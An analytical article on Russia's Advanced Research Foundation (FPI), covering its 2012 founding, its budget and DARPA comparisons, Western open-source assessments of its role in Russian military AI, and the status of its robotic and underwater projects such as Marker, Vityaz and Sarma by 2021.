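# Western assessments of Russia's Advanced Research Foundation (FPI) and its track record

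## FPI's founding and the first comparisons with DARPA, 2012 to 2017

The Advanced Research Foundation (Fond perspektivnykh issledovaniy, or FPI) is a Russian state body, founded in October 2012 and based in Moscow, that funds high-risk research with military uses. From the start people called it "the Russian DARPA", after the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, whose early funding helped produce the internet, stealth aircraft and the Global Positioning System. Analysts outside Russia have asked how closely FPI resembles DARPA, how many of its announced systems reached the troops, and how much it matters to Russian work on military artificial intelligence (AI). English names for the foundation include Advanced Research Foundation (ARF), Future Research Fund and Foundation for Advanced Studies.

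### The 2012 law

In September 2010, Dmitry Medvedev, then president, told a meeting on the defence industry that Russia needed an organisation to seek out and commission risky breakthrough technologies, and he gave DARPA as the example. *Defense Innovation in Russia* (Adamsky, 2014) traces the idea to proposals by Andrei Kokoshin in the early 1990s. Dmitry Rogozin, a nationalist politician who had become the deputy prime minister in charge of the defence industry, pushed for the foundation through 2012 and got it into law. The Moscow Times called it his "brainchild" (*Military Research Foundation to Receive $100M in 2014*, 2014). The lower house of parliament passed the bill on 28 September 2012 and the upper house on 10 October, and President Vladimir Putin signed it on 16 October (RIA Novosti, *Putin Signs 'DARPA' Future Research Fund Bill*, 2012).

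Rogozin chaired both the new foundation and the Military-Industrial Commission, the government body that coordinates weapons orders. He wanted the director to be "a fireball who has a sense for the newest" (Medetsky, 2013, *Military Research Agency Chief Appointed*). Putin chose Andrei Grigoryev, a retired lieutenant general with some experience with weapons prototypes.

*Принят закон о Фонде перспективных исследований* (2012), Siberian Federal University's notice of the law's passage, lists four main functions that the law gives FPI. FPI is to develop a scientific picture of critical threats to the country, set the main directions for high-risk research, find, order and test new ideas, and carry those ideas to the point where theory or experiment justifies putting them to use. The mandate ends there, well before production. Grigoryev similarly said that FPI would look 15 to 20 years ahead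 and build only demonstration prototypes. Any count of FPI systems in service should take into account that the law never made FPI responsible for putting them there. Russian planners nevertheless promised deliveries, and the first project they announced, a scheme for one soldier to control a family of battlefield robots, was due to go to the military by 2020.

### How FPI funds research

FPI gives the fullest description of how it works in an undated slide presentation with data up to 2023, *О Фонде перспективных исследований* ("About the Advanced Research Foundation"). FPI sets up laboratories under its own direction and recruits mostly young specialists for them by competition. It pays them the highest of several average wages (for the enterprise, the type of job, the industry or the region) and adds bonuses for good project work and new intellectual property. It caps overheads at 10%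 and allows no profit in the price of a project, so a partner firm earns nothing on the research itself and presumably has to make its money from later orders.

The largest grants go to full projects, which involve industrial partners and can receive up to 2 billion roubles over two to three years. A project should raise a technology from readiness level 3 to level 6. On this nine-level scale, level 3 is roughly a laboratory proof of concept and level 6 a prototype that works in realistic conditions. FPI then transfers the results to the Defence Ministry, the industry ministry, state corporations or other customers, free of charge for defence purposes.

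FPI reports 878 pieces of intellectual property from 2013 to 2023, of which it passed 253 to federal bodies and state corporations and licensed 514 to other organisations. These figures are a poor measure of its contribution to weapons, because FPI's rules count a project result as implemented if somebody uses it in a strategic planning document, in further research or in another FPI project, even if it never reaches soldiers.

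### The DARPA model

DARPA has been part of the US defence department since 1958. *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) says it is distinctive mainly because of its programme managers, who number about 100 in a staff of a little over 200. They come from universities and companies and usually stay three to five years. With their directors' agreement, they can start a project without peer review or stop one that misses its milestones. DARPA has no laboratories of its own and contracts the work out, mostly to industry. It generally funds an idea for three to five years, just long enough to learn whether it is feasible. It expects failures, which have included research on telepathy in the 1970s and a "mechanical elephant" for the jungles of Vietnam. If a technology works, the armed services have to take it over and fund the later stages of development.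 They are not always willing to, and the Air Force at first resisted investment in stealth. Congress has long worried about projects that succeed technically but are never adopted.

On paper, FPI and DARPA end their work on a project at about the same stage. DARPA describes its task as proof of concept and leaves implementation to "transition partners". A fair comparison would therefore look at the share of each agency's finished projects that its country's armed forces adopted, rather than fault FPI merely for not equipping troops itself. Nobody has a reliable figure for DARPA. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, first criticized DARPA's record-keeping on handovers in 1974 and still found it inconsistent four decades later.

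FPI and DARPA differ more clearly in their staff and their attitude to risk. In January 2014 FPI had a staff of 30, a third of the number planned, and was running 12 projects chosen from about 1,000 proposals. Panin (2014) reported in *Weapons Research Agency Strives To Rival U.S. Counterpart* that Putin told FPI's managers that month to be ambitious but realistic and to build "no sand castles". DARPA's managers, by contrast, often reject projects for being too modest.

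### The money

Even specialists were at first unsure how large FPI's budget was. Adamsky found that some Russian sources put it at $3 billion to $12 billion a year, which would have exceeded DARPA's, while others correctly gave the same numbers in roubles, about a thirtieth as much.

FPI's budget fell by 12.5% in 2014, from 3.8 billion roubles to 3.325 billion. TASS (2014) reported these figures on 20 January, citing FPI's press service. FPI's spokesman explained that the first year had cost more because the foundation was setting itself up. On 21 January The Moscow Times ran two articles that both put the 2014 budget at 3.3 billion roubles, about $100 million, but one reported a 12.5% cut and the other, by Panin, reported a rise from 2.3 billion. The 2.3 billion figure probably comes from FPI's first three-year plan, of August 2013, because Adamsky gives that sum as the estimated budget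 for the plan's eight projects.

DARPA's budget at the time was about $2.8 billion a year, 28 times FPI's $100 million. The gap is far smaller as a share of each country's military spending. Panin put Russia's military spending for 2014 at 1.5 trillion roubles, which makes FPI's share about 0.2%. Russian experts cited by Adamsky put DARPA's share of the US defence budget at 0.45%. By this measure, Russia gave this kind of research roughly half the priority that the United States did, but FPI's smaller budget meant it could try only a small fraction of the ideas that DARPA could.

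No annual budget figure for FPI after 2014 has been found. A single project can receive up to 2 billion roubles, which suggests that either the total budget has grown considerably or few projects receive close to that much. DARPA's published budget is $4.322 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, with $5.039 billion requested for 2027.

### The assessors and their evidence

Much of the later Western writing on FPI comes from a few people. Samuel Bendett is an adviser in the Russia Studies Program at CNA, a federally funded US research centre that serves the Navy and other defence agencies. *Samuel Bendett*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists uncrewed military systems and AI among his subjects. With Edmonds and six others, he wrote CNA's 2021 survey of Russian AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*. Katarzyna Zysk, a professor at the Norwegian Institute for Defence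 Studies in Oslo, wrote *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (2023), a study of Russian defence AI. Zysk argues that Russia is following the American path to innovation under radically different political, economic and legal conditions, and finds no evidence that its leaders have taken the difference into account.

All of them make open-source assessments, using only public material such as laws, official statements, news reports and military journals. Edmonds and colleagues acknowledge that their chapter on the military relies on Russian news reports, that many of the people who speak and write about AI do not necessarily understand it, and that their survey is not a technical review. Zysk adds that many of the Russian strategy documents on the subject remain classified.

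Public material can show when an organisation was founded, who won a contract, or that a prototype appeared at an exhibition. In wartime it can also show which systems reach the front. It is a poor guide to whether a machine performs as its maker says, and it tends to make FPI look better than it is, because officials announce projects more readily than cancellations. Secrecy can have the opposite effect, since the military may prefer to hide a successful system. Adamsky faced these limits at the very beginning, when no documentation was available for seven of the eight projects in the 2013 plan. Checking claims through contact with Russian researchers may be getting harder too. A law that Putin signed in 2025 lets the Federal Security Service monitor Russian scientific institutions' dealings with foreigners, according to Meduza's *Putin signs law giving FSB oversight of Russia's scientific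 collaboration abroad* (2025).

### Early judgements

The first sceptics were Russian. When Grigoryev took over in early 2013, the defence journalist Alexander Golts told Medetsky that Russia had no community of experts able to identify promising ideas, and that most of its plants were too outdated to make new high-tech products. A year later Igor Korotchenko, editor-in-chief of the magazine *National Defense*, made a similar point to Panin about the lack of experts. He added that most of the proposals reaching FPI reworked old research, and that Russian planners looked only three to five years ahead when they should look 10 to 20. He still thought the idea promising. "It is unlikely that they will invent the Internet", he said, but it was too early to judge.

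The criticism about specialists is the most damaging, because the American model depends on people who can pick a field and are free to back their choice, and more money would not have supplied such people. The criticism about time is weaker, because DARPA's own projects usually run for three to five years, the same span Rogozin planned for FPI's research teams. Korotchenko, however, was talking about the planning culture behind the projects, which is harder to measure, and Grigoryev at least professed to take a longer view.

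In January 2014 Adamsky, then at the Israeli university IDC Herzliya, wrote the most substantial early assessment from outside Russia. He places FPI in an older Russian argument over whether military theory should guide technology or the reverse. One camp, whose best-known advocate was the military theorist Makhmut Gareev, wanted planners to work out how future wars would be fought and only then order weapons. Because Russia lagged behind the West, this camp also favoured an asymmetric response. Russia would look for a much cheaper way to disrupt an expensive Western system instead of matching it, working in a field where Russian industry was already strong. In Adamsky's view, FPI's credo "strongly resonates" with this thinking.

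The evidence that FPI pursued an asymmetric strategy is weak, because its stated priorities and tasks were aimed at catching up. Officials named robotics, new materials, microelectronics, cyber and hypersonic flight as priority fields, and these overlap heavily with DARPA's. Rogozin spoke of a lag of decades in core defence technologies, which FPI was meant to help close. With an asymmetric strategy, FPI could have borrowed DARPA's form without sharing its aims, and a small budget would have mattered less.

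Adamsky also collected three complaints, again mostly from Russian commentators:

- **Redundancy.** The Defence Ministry was setting up its own department for breakthrough technologies, with no clear division of labour.
- **Bureaucracy.** FPI had too many layers of managers and boards. It also stood outside the Defence Ministry, which might leave it without administrative power, and it would have no research base of its own.
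- **Corruption.** FPI could choose projects without tenders or much oversight, which invited kickbacks.

Some of these weaknesses would also count against DARPA, which has no research base either and which Congress deliberately freed from many procurement rules. But DARPA is inside the defence department, close to senior officials and to the services that might buy the results. FPI is outside the ministry and may have a rival within it. This looks like the more serious handicap, because it directly affects whether anyone would adopt a finished prototype.

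In his conclusion, Adamsky cited an estimate that Russian military research as a whole would need around ten years to produce tangible results, and he doubted that Russia could build what its theorists imagined. But he warned against dismissing the theorists, because their Soviet predecessors in the early 1980s had correctly foreseen how technology would change war, even though their country could not build the weapons.

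The next notable Western assessment came just after this period, in August 2018. In *Chinese and Russian Defense Innovation, with American Characteristics*, Bendett and Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese defence innovation, placed FPI among the "would-be imitators" inspired by DARPA's success. They judged FPI "much smaller" than DARPA but credited it with an "impressive" portfolio that included AI and autonomous systems. Their assessment was much more favourable than those of Adamsky and the Russian critics, but it concerned the range of FPI's research, and they named no FPI system that had reached the troops.

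## FPI's weight in Russian military AI before the war, 2018 to 2021

In March 2018 FPI announced that it had prepared proposals for the Defence Ministry on how Russia should develop AI. The proposals covered four areas of work: image recognition, speech recognition, control of autonomous military systems, and support for weapons throughout their life cycle, including maintenance and logistics. A few weeks later, *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up* (Bendett 2018) presented the plan to American readers as an attempt to standardise the field. If the ministry had adopted the plan, FPI would have set the agenda for Russian military AI as well as carrying out part of the work.

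### What became of the proposal

There is little sign that the ministry adopted the proposal. Bendett described it in 2018 and twice in 2020 without mentioning any response. The FPI entry in CNA's 2021 study also describes the proposal but no response. Edmonds and colleagues write there that FPI had "prepared" proposals. Bendett told an audience in 2020 that FPI had "submitted" a plan, which is slightly stronger wording but does not show that the ministry accepted it.

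The ministry was meanwhile making its own plan. An AI conference it held with the education ministry and the Russian Academy of Sciences on 14 and 15 March 2018 produced ten recommendations. Bendett (2018), in *Here is How the Russian Military Is Organizing to Develop AI*, explained that the ministry's leaders hoped to out-organise their American and Chinese competitors because they could not outspend them. The news digest OODA Loop lists the titles of the ten recommendations, which include a consortium for AI and big data, a state system of AI training, a national AI centre, AI war games and an AI laboratory at ERA, the ministry's new technology campus at Anapa on the Black Sea. None of the titles matches any of FPI's four lines, but the ministry could still have pursued both plans, since its own dealt with institutions and FPI's with research topics.

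How the ministry later divided its research is better evidence. Bendett described this in a June 2020 talk at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published as *Transcript from Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI* (2020). He said the ministry's own statements named three areas of AI research: knowledge-based systems to improve existing weapons, neural networks, and heuristic search, a way of solving problems faster when classical methods are too slow. These are mostly techniques, whereas FPI's four lines are tasks. ERA had a third scheme of 14 priority fields, which Zysk lists in a chapter of *Advanced military technology in Russia* (2021), a Chatham House volume by Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues. The fields include AI, robotics, and technical vision and pattern recognition, but not speech recognition or life-cycle support.

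Almost any army would want machines that recognise images and steer themselves, so some overlap was bound to occur. The ministry's interest in both does not show whether FPI influenced it.

The four lines fit FPI's own projects better. In 2019 FPI said it would use AI to interpret satellite images for security and defence, according to an issue of CNA's newsletter *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020). Its experimental ground robot, Marker, served as a test bed for autonomous movement and voice control. The proposal may therefore have been partly a request for the ministry to back work that FPI was already doing or wanted to do. The newsletter's closest example of the fourth line came from outside FPI. Rostec, the state conglomerate that makes much of Russia's military equipment, and the software company Zyfra were building a system to predict how engines for the Yak-130 training jet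 would perform in tests.

FPI also seems to have had little say in civilian AI policy. According to Edmonds and colleagues, the government had Sber, Russia's largest bank, draft all major national AI documents. The American Foreign Policy Council, a think tank where Bendett was a fellow, named seven of the institutions behind a later civilian plan for digital technologies, and FPI is not among them. The plan does not publicly name the Defence Ministry.

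### How CNA mapped the field

CNA worked on its study for a year for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office then responsible for bringing AI into the US armed forces. The team began with a newsletter every two weeks and published more than twenty issues. The issue of 1 July 2020 is typical. It has 14 short items, each summarising Russian reports on a development, most with a comment by CNA, and ends with a profile of FPI.

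The study team collected Russian-language legal documents, official statements, company product information, military journals and conference papers. It also asked CNA specialists in autonomy and AI to help judge the technical significance of what it found.

Edmonds and colleagues say the newsletters were critical for working out which organisations existed and how they were connected. The method suits that purpose but is much less suited to measuring how much each organisation contributed, because a body that issues many announcements will appear often whatever the quality of its research.

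An appendix describes 14 key players in defence AI. FPI comes third, after two Defence Ministry bodies, but the authors do not say that the order is a ranking. The entries for FPI, ERA and Rostec give no budgets or staff numbers. The authors credit FPI with numerous laboratories for aerial, ground and underwater robotics and with a centre for robotics development. They also call it "roughly analogous" to DARPA, but this comparison calls for some caution because its footnote cites FPI's own website and the entry does not compare the two agencies' staff, methods or results.

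FPI is less prominent in the body of the study. Edmonds and colleagues write that the Defence Ministry drives military innovation through its State Armament Programmes, the long-term plans for buying weapons. Rostec and other defence companies help to carry it out, with money from "special incubators", which presumably include FPI. Of the 41 systems in the study's main list of military AI and autonomy, four name FPI as a maker and at least 12 name Rostec. FPI's four are all unmanned vehicles or robots, and make up a considerable share of the 15 entries in that category. FPI has no entries under command systems, electronic warfare or air defence.

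### ERA and Rostec

ERA was FPI's most direct competitor for the leading role in research. Putin created it by decree in June 2018, and in 2019 the ministry named it the military's main centre for AI research, development and testing. An AI laboratory opened there in 2020. Young military scientists live and work on the 75-acre campus alongside staff from state and private companies. Zysk reports that more than 100 defence enterprises were to contribute joint projects to its "bank of ideas", and that eight military scientific units were working there by March 2021.

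The ministry kept adding research bodies of its own. It already had a robotics research centre and a directorate for advanced technologies, which oversaw ERA and coordinated contractors for military robots. In April 2021 it announced plans for a separate AI department. By then, the complaint of redundancy that Adamsky had recorded looked well founded, at least for AI.

FPI and ERA also worked together. FPI paid for several projects on swarms (groups of robots that coordinate among themselves), and ERA's researchers tested them. Bendett pointed out in his June 2020 talk that solutions developed at ERA would belong to the military, because the ministry runs the campus. But the ministry also gets FPI's results free of charge, so ERA's place inside the ministry probably mattered more than the military's ownership of its work.

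ERA's achievements are harder to judge. Its status as the main AI centre shows what the ministry intended, and the 2019 results that Zysk cites, on subjects such as medical diagnosis, technical vision and drone control, come from the ministry's own assessment. ERA had then existed for about a year. Although officials favoured ERA, there is little evidence that it had overtaken FPI in research.

Rostec's strength was in industry. It consists of some 800 entities. Edmonds and colleagues list a weapon station, a counter-drone system and "smart" munitions among its AI products. Rostec was also developing a control system for groups of robots, which the developer claimed would make combat systems three times as effective. The study gives no test results to support this figure.

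Rostec was a partner as well as a competitor. Sozvezdie, a Rostec company that makes communications and electronic warfare equipment, worked on Marker, as did the state aviation institute GosNIIAS and the Southern Federal University in Rostov-on-Don. Edmonds and colleagues note that Marker gave public and private companies a chance to build relationships with the ministry. This may have been one of FPI's more useful functions, because they found little direct cooperation between civilian and military researchers and could not tell whether private companies were joining the ministry's AI effort.

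However, if the military wanted a weapon based on an FPI prototype, it would often have to get it from a Rostec factory, and Rostec had its own projects to promote.

### Bendett's account in 2020

Bendett gave FPI a larger role when he spoke for himself. In October 2020 the host of the Mind Matters News podcast *AI Development in Russia* asked him who was working on AI for the Russian military. He named "two major lines of effort", FPI and ERA, before mentioning Rostec and the universities. In June he had called FPI "one of the main focal points" for unmanned and autonomous technology, while describing ERA as the future home of the ministry's central AI research.

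The June version is easier to defend. It matches the study's list, where FPI appears only among unmanned systems, and it allows for the large part of military AI that does not involve robots, such as software that helps commanders sort through information. Bendett himself told Mind Matters News that the Russian military at that point wanted AI mainly as a decision-making tool.

Bendett also co-wrote the study, so the two accounts are not independent and probably don't reflect a real disagreement. On the podcast he was describing where new ideas came from, while the study covers everyone involved in the field, including an arms exporter and a submarine design bureau. FPI could well have been one of two main centres for exploratory research and still had a modest place in a system that the ministry and Rostec dominated.

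Bendett told Mind Matters News that FPI worked on proofs of concept, and that it did not matter whether a project succeeded or failed so long as FPI could show that something could work. By this standard, FPI could be important without a single weapon in service. In June he had gone further, acknowledging that the budgets of FPI and ERA were a fraction of American ones but arguing that Russia did not have to match the United States dollar for dollar. He argued that it needed one specific breakthrough that it could spread across the armed forces, and he expected work from FPI and ERA to "eventually be incorporated into the Russian military".

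The first half of this argument is reasonable and a good case for having an organisation like FPI. The second half depends on people outside FPI, because spreading a breakthrough across an army requires the ministry to order the equipment and factories to build it. Bendett's examples of Russia doing this successfully were reconnaissance drones, whose numbers rose from about 140 in 2012 to over 2,000 in 2020, and he did not credit FPI with any of them.

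### A broader and newer portfolio

In a chapter of the volume by Bendett and colleagues, Zysk writes that FPI's programmes at first featured Soviet-era projects that other companies had developed, which supports Korotchenko's complaint about reworked research. Zysk adds that FPI then gradually moved into newer fields, giving high priority to AI and concentrating on unmanned vehicles, autonomous systems and automated decision-making.

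According to the Defence Ministry, FPI was running 40 projects in 2020, 15 of which it had started in 2019. The portfolio had more than tripled since January 2014. If 2019 was a typical year, projects lasted a little under three years on average, which is within FPI's own limit for full projects. FPI was therefore probably finishing a dozen or more projects a year by 2020, and each needed somebody to adopt it.

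These figures come from an article by Major-General Andrey Goncharov, head of the ministry's advanced technologies directorate. Goncharov was in a position to know the number of projects, but that number does not measure their quality or show how many of the 40 involved AI. Zysk's examples also include superconductors, 3D printing with several metals, and very thin materials for camouflage, so AI was a priority within a mixed portfolio.

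Zysk and CNA describe FPI's purpose differently. Zysk says its task was to develop civil and dual-use technology, while ERA focused explicitly on the armed forces. Edmonds and colleagues, in the CNA report, describe FPI's goal as research for national defence and state security. FPI has both civilian and military customers, so each description covers part of its work. If Zysk's is more accurate, it would help explain why the ministry wanted its own AI centre.

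Zysk is the main source here from outside CNA, but is not wholly independent of it. On the priority that Russia and FPI gave to AI, Zysk cites CNA's newsletters, Keith Dear's 2019 article in the *RUSI Journal*, and *The Outsider*, a 2020 study by Julien Nocetti for the French institute Ifri. For FPI's individual projects, Zysk relies on FPI's website and Russian news agencies, as CNA did. When CNA and Zysk agree about FPI, they may be repeating the same Russian announcements.

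Spending figures offer a rough independent check on FPI's weight in Russian AI. In April 2018 Bendett estimated that all of Russia's domestic investment in AI came to about 700 million roubles a year, or $12.5 million. FPI's 2014 budget was more than four times that, and one of its largest projects could cost as much per year as the whole national estimate. The estimate probably left out most defence research. If it didn't, FPI had enough money to be one of the largest funders of AI in Russia. Without a breakdown of FPI's spending, there is no way to tell how much it put into AI.

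Even a leading role in Russian AI would have been a small one internationally. Edmonds and colleagues cite a report from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology that put Russia's investment in AI at 1/350th of China's. In its summary of their work, CNA writes that Russia "may not be a primary driver of AI innovation", but that it prioritizes exploiting advances in the field.

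## What FPI's projects had delivered by 2021

By 2021 FPI had been running projects for about eight years, long enough for some of its work to have reached the army, but none of the FPI systems listed in an appendix to CNA's 2021 study was in service. The appendix is the best single record of FPI's progress. It covers Russian military systems that public reports had linked to AI or autonomy and gives the development status of each.

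### CNA's status scale

CNA sorted the systems into four stages, going by what manufacturers, military personnel and journalists had announced:

1. Basic research: a company or military body has announced work on a technology, usually with a brief description of its purpose.
2. Prototype development and field tests: a prototype exists and is undergoing field tests.
3. Fielded prototype: a small number of prototypes are going through more rigorous testing, possibly in Syria.
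4. Accepted and in production: the system has passed its tests, the military has accepted it, and production for military units is beginning.

In CNA's table, a "fielded prototype" is a machine that is still on trial and that ordinary units may never receive. The table uses "scaled production" for systems the military has accepted.

The table has 151 rows, of which 32 are in scaled production (one of them "limited"). FPI made or co-made eight of the systems:

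| System | FPI's partner | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | None listed | Ground vehicle for testing technologies | Fielded prototype |
| Vityaz | Rubin | Deep-water missions | Fielded prototype, possibly heading for production |
| Sarma | Lazurit | Underwater reconnaissance and transport in the Arctic | Fielded prototype |
| Fedor | Android Technology | Humanoid robot for dangerous places, including space | Fielded prototype |
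| Nerekhta | Degtyaryov plant | Ground vehicle for guard duty and combat | Development prototype, in limited production with the Kungas system |
| Iceberg | Rubin | Underwater system for Arctic extraction and reconnaissance | Development prototype |
| Teledroid | Android Technology | Humanoid robot for dangerous places, including space | Development prototype |
| Unnamed helicopter drone | None listed | Reconnaissance | Development prototype |

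The machines that had reached the troops came from other developers. Rostec made the Uran-6, a demining robot, and the Uran-9, an armed one, and the Russian military had tested both in Syria. A company called the Special Technology Center made the Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone. CNA lists all three as being in scaled production.

Eight systems are too few to prove that FPI did worse than other Russian developers. Many of the 151 rows are not a fair comparison because they are manned aircraft, artillery and air defence systems with some automation added. Without them, 114 rows of unmanned vehicles and robots remain, 23 of them (about 20%) in scaled production. At that rate, one or two of FPI's eight systems would have been in production, but eight systems picked at random from the 114 would include none about 15% of the time. In addition, most of the 23 are reconnaissance drones and engineering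 robots, which need much less AI than a vehicle like Marker.

The status labels are also rough. CNA lists the autonomous Kamaz truck as being in scaled production, but describes it as a university project that had driven some 3,000 kilometres around its own compound and still carried a driver. The label presumably refers to the ordinary truck. CNA makes the opposite error with Bylina, an electronic warfare system, which it lists as a fielded prototype despite writing that the military began fielding it in 2018. CNA's only source for FPI's helicopter drone is a news item from January 2017, so the project could have advanced or ended by 2021 without CNA knowing.

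Nerekhta probably came closest to entering service. By 2021 it had become part of Kungas, a set of ground robots from another design bureau, and was in limited production with the rest of the set. But CNA lists Kungas as a fielded prototype, so the "limited production" was probably a batch for trials.

Fedor had at least worked outside a laboratory, though not in a military role. Roscosmos, the state space agency, flew it on a mission to the International Space Station in August and September 2019. By 2021 Dmitry Rogozin, who had pushed FPI into law and now headed Roscosmos, was talking of using robots on the outside of a planned Russian station.

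### Marker

Marker had more to do with military AI than anything else FPI was building. FPI was developing it for the Defence Ministry with Android Technology, the company behind Fedor, and called it a "soldier's assistant on the battlefield". Its modular design lets researchers fit different equipment to the same vehicle and test machine vision, communications, navigation and swarming. The other contributors were a Rostec company, a state institute, a university and, according to CNA, Plaz and Kvant. FPI planned five variants: two on tracks, two on wheels, and one that would incorporate the results of the earlier research.

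The Marker vehicle can carry a machine gun, anti-tank missiles and grenade launchers. In an FPI video, a soldier uses his own weapon to mark a target for the vehicle. FPI also intended Marker to launch small quadcopters, which would scout ahead or attack targets by crashing into them.

In these examples a human still chooses the target or gives the order, but FPI wanted far more autonomy. Oleg Martyanov, the head of its robotics centre, described five Markers carrying out a task by themselves and sharing information. He said the final aim was to "teach" Marker to act independently at a great distance from its operator.

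The main public evidence of progress was a driving test. FPI announced that Marker had travelled 30 kilometres across rough country in autonomous mode, and CNA's table links to the announcement. If this is accurate, Marker could find a path and avoid obstacles over a useful distance. But the distance alone does not show how fast it went, how often people intervened, or whether FPI had mapped the route beforehand. A combat robot must also tell enemies from friends and keep working when somebody jams its communications, and five robots working together must divide tasks among themselves.

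CNA judged that Russia did not yet appear able to produce the fully autonomous military vehicles that FPI envisaged, although it was experimenting with the technology. In their Chatham House volume of September 2021, Bendett and colleagues similarly wrote that Russia was "a long way" from combining aerial and ground vehicles for better battlefield management. FPI wanted to try out something similar with Marker and its quadcopters. Bendett worked on both publications, so the two judgements are not independent. Neither rests on published trial results, but nothing FPI had announced by then contradicts them.

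CNA also noticed that Russian companies were increasingly adding remote control or autonomy to existing tanks and armoured vehicles, which saved them the time and cost of designing a new machine. This trend could have hurt Marker's chances of production, because an army that can convert vehicles it already owns has less reason to buy a new one from FPI, though it might still want Marker's software and sensors.

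### Vityaz and the deep sea

In May 2020 the submersible Vityaz reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench, the deepest explored part of the ocean. Rubin, which designed over 85% of Soviet and Russian submarines, built it with FPI and the navy. The dive was FPI's clearest technical success before the war, because surviving the pressure at that depth is less open to interpretation than completing a 30-kilometre drive.

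The claims about Vityaz's AI are much less well supported. The developers said that onboard AI improved the vehicle's situational awareness and decision-making. The dive did not test this, because a vehicle could in principle reach the bottom and return by following fixed instructions. To support the claim, the developers would have to give an example of a decision Vityaz made in response to something they had not foreseen, and CNA reports none.

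Vityaz also had a weaker military record than Galtel, an underwater robot from an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences. CNA classes both as fielded prototypes that might go into production. But in 2017 Galtel patrolled the waters off Tartus, the Russian navy's base in Syria, and surveyed the sea floor there. This was the only military mission by an underwater robot in the Middle East that the Defence Ministry had officially admitted.

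Bendett and colleagues nevertheless called Russia's ability to make and test deep-diving unmanned vehicles "one of the greatest challenges to Western and NATO forces". This is probably the most favourable Western judgement from this period that bears on FPI's projects. It is compatible with CNA's finding that Vityaz was a prototype, because it concerns what Russia could build and test, not a fleet already at sea.

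FPI's share of the credit is harder to judge. CNA's table lists Rubin as a maker of nine underwater systems, only two of them with FPI, and a bureau with its experience would have been strong in this field anyway. Vityaz, however, might not have been built without FPI, because a navy has little immediate need for a vehicle that can reach the world's deepest trench, and FPI exists to fund such projects.

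### Sarma and the Arctic drone

CNA's study almost certainly mislabelled Sarma as a fielded prototype, citing only a news item from October 2018. In April 2021, shortly before the study appeared, FPI announced that it would test Sarma later that year. That October, CNA's newsletter *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (2021) reported that FPI expected to have a demonstrator in two to three years. FPI may have planned to test a simpler version first, but a vehicle whose demonstrator was due in 2023 or 2024 was not going through rigorous final trials in 2021. This leaves FPI with three fielded prototypes instead of four.

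FPI was developing a propulsion system for Sarma that needed no outside air, probably a fuel cell that makes electricity from hydrogen and oxygen. With it, Sarma was meant to stay underwater for three months and travel up to 8,000 kilometres, an average of less than 4 kilometres an hour. That would suit slow work under the Arctic ice, such as mapping the sea floor or maintaining communication lines for the oil and gas industry. FPI acknowledged that financing was difficult and was looking for money from other state companies, including the nuclear corporation Rosatom. If FPI needed outside money to build a demonstrator, its own budget probably seriously limited what it could finish.

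The Arctic drone is a worse case, because some readers mistook a planned aircraft for an existing one. *Russia Plans More Arctic UAVs* (Bendett 2019) repeated a report by the state news agency TASS that FPI was working on a drone able to fly for four days without landing. Defense One, which published the article, wrote in its summary that FPI "wants" such a drone. The trade site DroneBelow (2019) quoted the original requirement that the aircraft "should" stay up for at least four days at high latitudes. This was a very demanding goal. The Arctic drones that Kalashnikov had just announced could fly for up to 250 minutes, and CNA gives the Altius, a large military drone then in development, 24 to 48 hours.

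A couple of years later, *There's a Race for Arctic-Capable Drones Going On, and the United States Is Losing*, an article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, said that FPI had in 2019 "announced a drone capable of" flying for four days. The wording is just about defensible, but the four-day flight time was a requirement, which is poor evidence for the article's claim that American drones were falling behind.

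CNA's table lists no drone that can fly for four days, even though a single mention of AI or autonomy was enough for a system to qualify. *Russia to Replace Helicopters With Drones in Inhospitable Arctic* (The Moscow Times, July 2024) reported that Russian researchers were still "looking into" four-day flights, but did not name FPI. This may be old news, since the passage also mentions vertical take-off and state money for university research on Arctic drones in much the same terms as Bendett's article five years earlier. There is no good public evidence that FPI's drone ever flew.

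Bendett's article describes Russian army units training in the winter of 2018 to 2019 with the Orlan-10 and other small drones that were already in production.

### Whether fielding is the right test

FPI can fairly reply that, like DARPA, it was never supposed to equip the army itself. Its full projects end at readiness level 6, which corresponds roughly to a "development prototype under field test" or a "fielded prototype" on CNA's scale. All eight of FPI's systems have one of these labels. If the labels were accurate, FPI had generally taken its projects about as far as it was meant to, and the decision to go further belonged to the ministry and industry.

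Another point in Marker's favour is that FPI designed it as a test bed, which can succeed even if nobody orders another. Bendett said in an October 2020 podcast interview, published as an edited extract in Mind Matters' *Russia Is Systematically Copying U.S. Military AI Robotics*, that Marker was supposed to help researchers work out how a ground vehicle could cooperate with several drones. Rostec planned something similar with an unmanned version of its T-14 Armata tank, which its developers said they would not mass-produce. Bendett and colleagues expected trials of ground robots to help define how Russian ground forces would fight in future, which would be useful even if none of the vehicles tested entered service.

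But FPI's managers sometimes made claims that went beyond building test beds. *Robots Will Replace Soldiers In Combat, Says Russia* (Atherton 2020) quotes FPI's deputy director, Vitaly Davydov, as predicting that robots would gradually replace soldiers because they act faster and more accurately. Two months later TASS published an interview with Martyanov under a headline about a future army of "Markers". FPI's first project, the family of battlefield robots, had a 2020 deadline, but Marker, the closest project in CNA's table, was still experimental in 2021. These predictions are a fair test of FPI's credibility, even if they are the wrong standard for judging its research.

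A fairer measure of the research would be how much technology FPI passed on to producers. This would require knowing, for each finished project, who took the results, whether they spent their own money developing them, and whether any part ended up in equipment the military bought. FPI's published intellectual property totals do not include this information.

CNA's table could miss most of FPI's influence because it lists whole systems by maker. If Rostec used an FPI navigation program in one of its vehicles, the vehicle would appear under Rostec's name. The table also covers only projects with some reported AI or autonomy, which leaves out FPI's work on materials and manufacturing. But FPI publicised a 30-kilometre drive, so it would presumably have publicised a production contract too, unless the contract was secret.

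By 2021 there were a few signs that FPI's technology was moving into other projects. Nerekhta had been incorporated into Kungas, another developer's system that was still a prototype. Several of Marker's partners also had military work of their own. The aviation institute GosNIIAS was developing neural networks for military ground vehicles, and the Southern Federal University was building swarms of ground and air robots for the ministry. They could easily have used what they learned on Marker in that work, but Nerekhta is the only project that can be traced by name from FPI into another developer's system.

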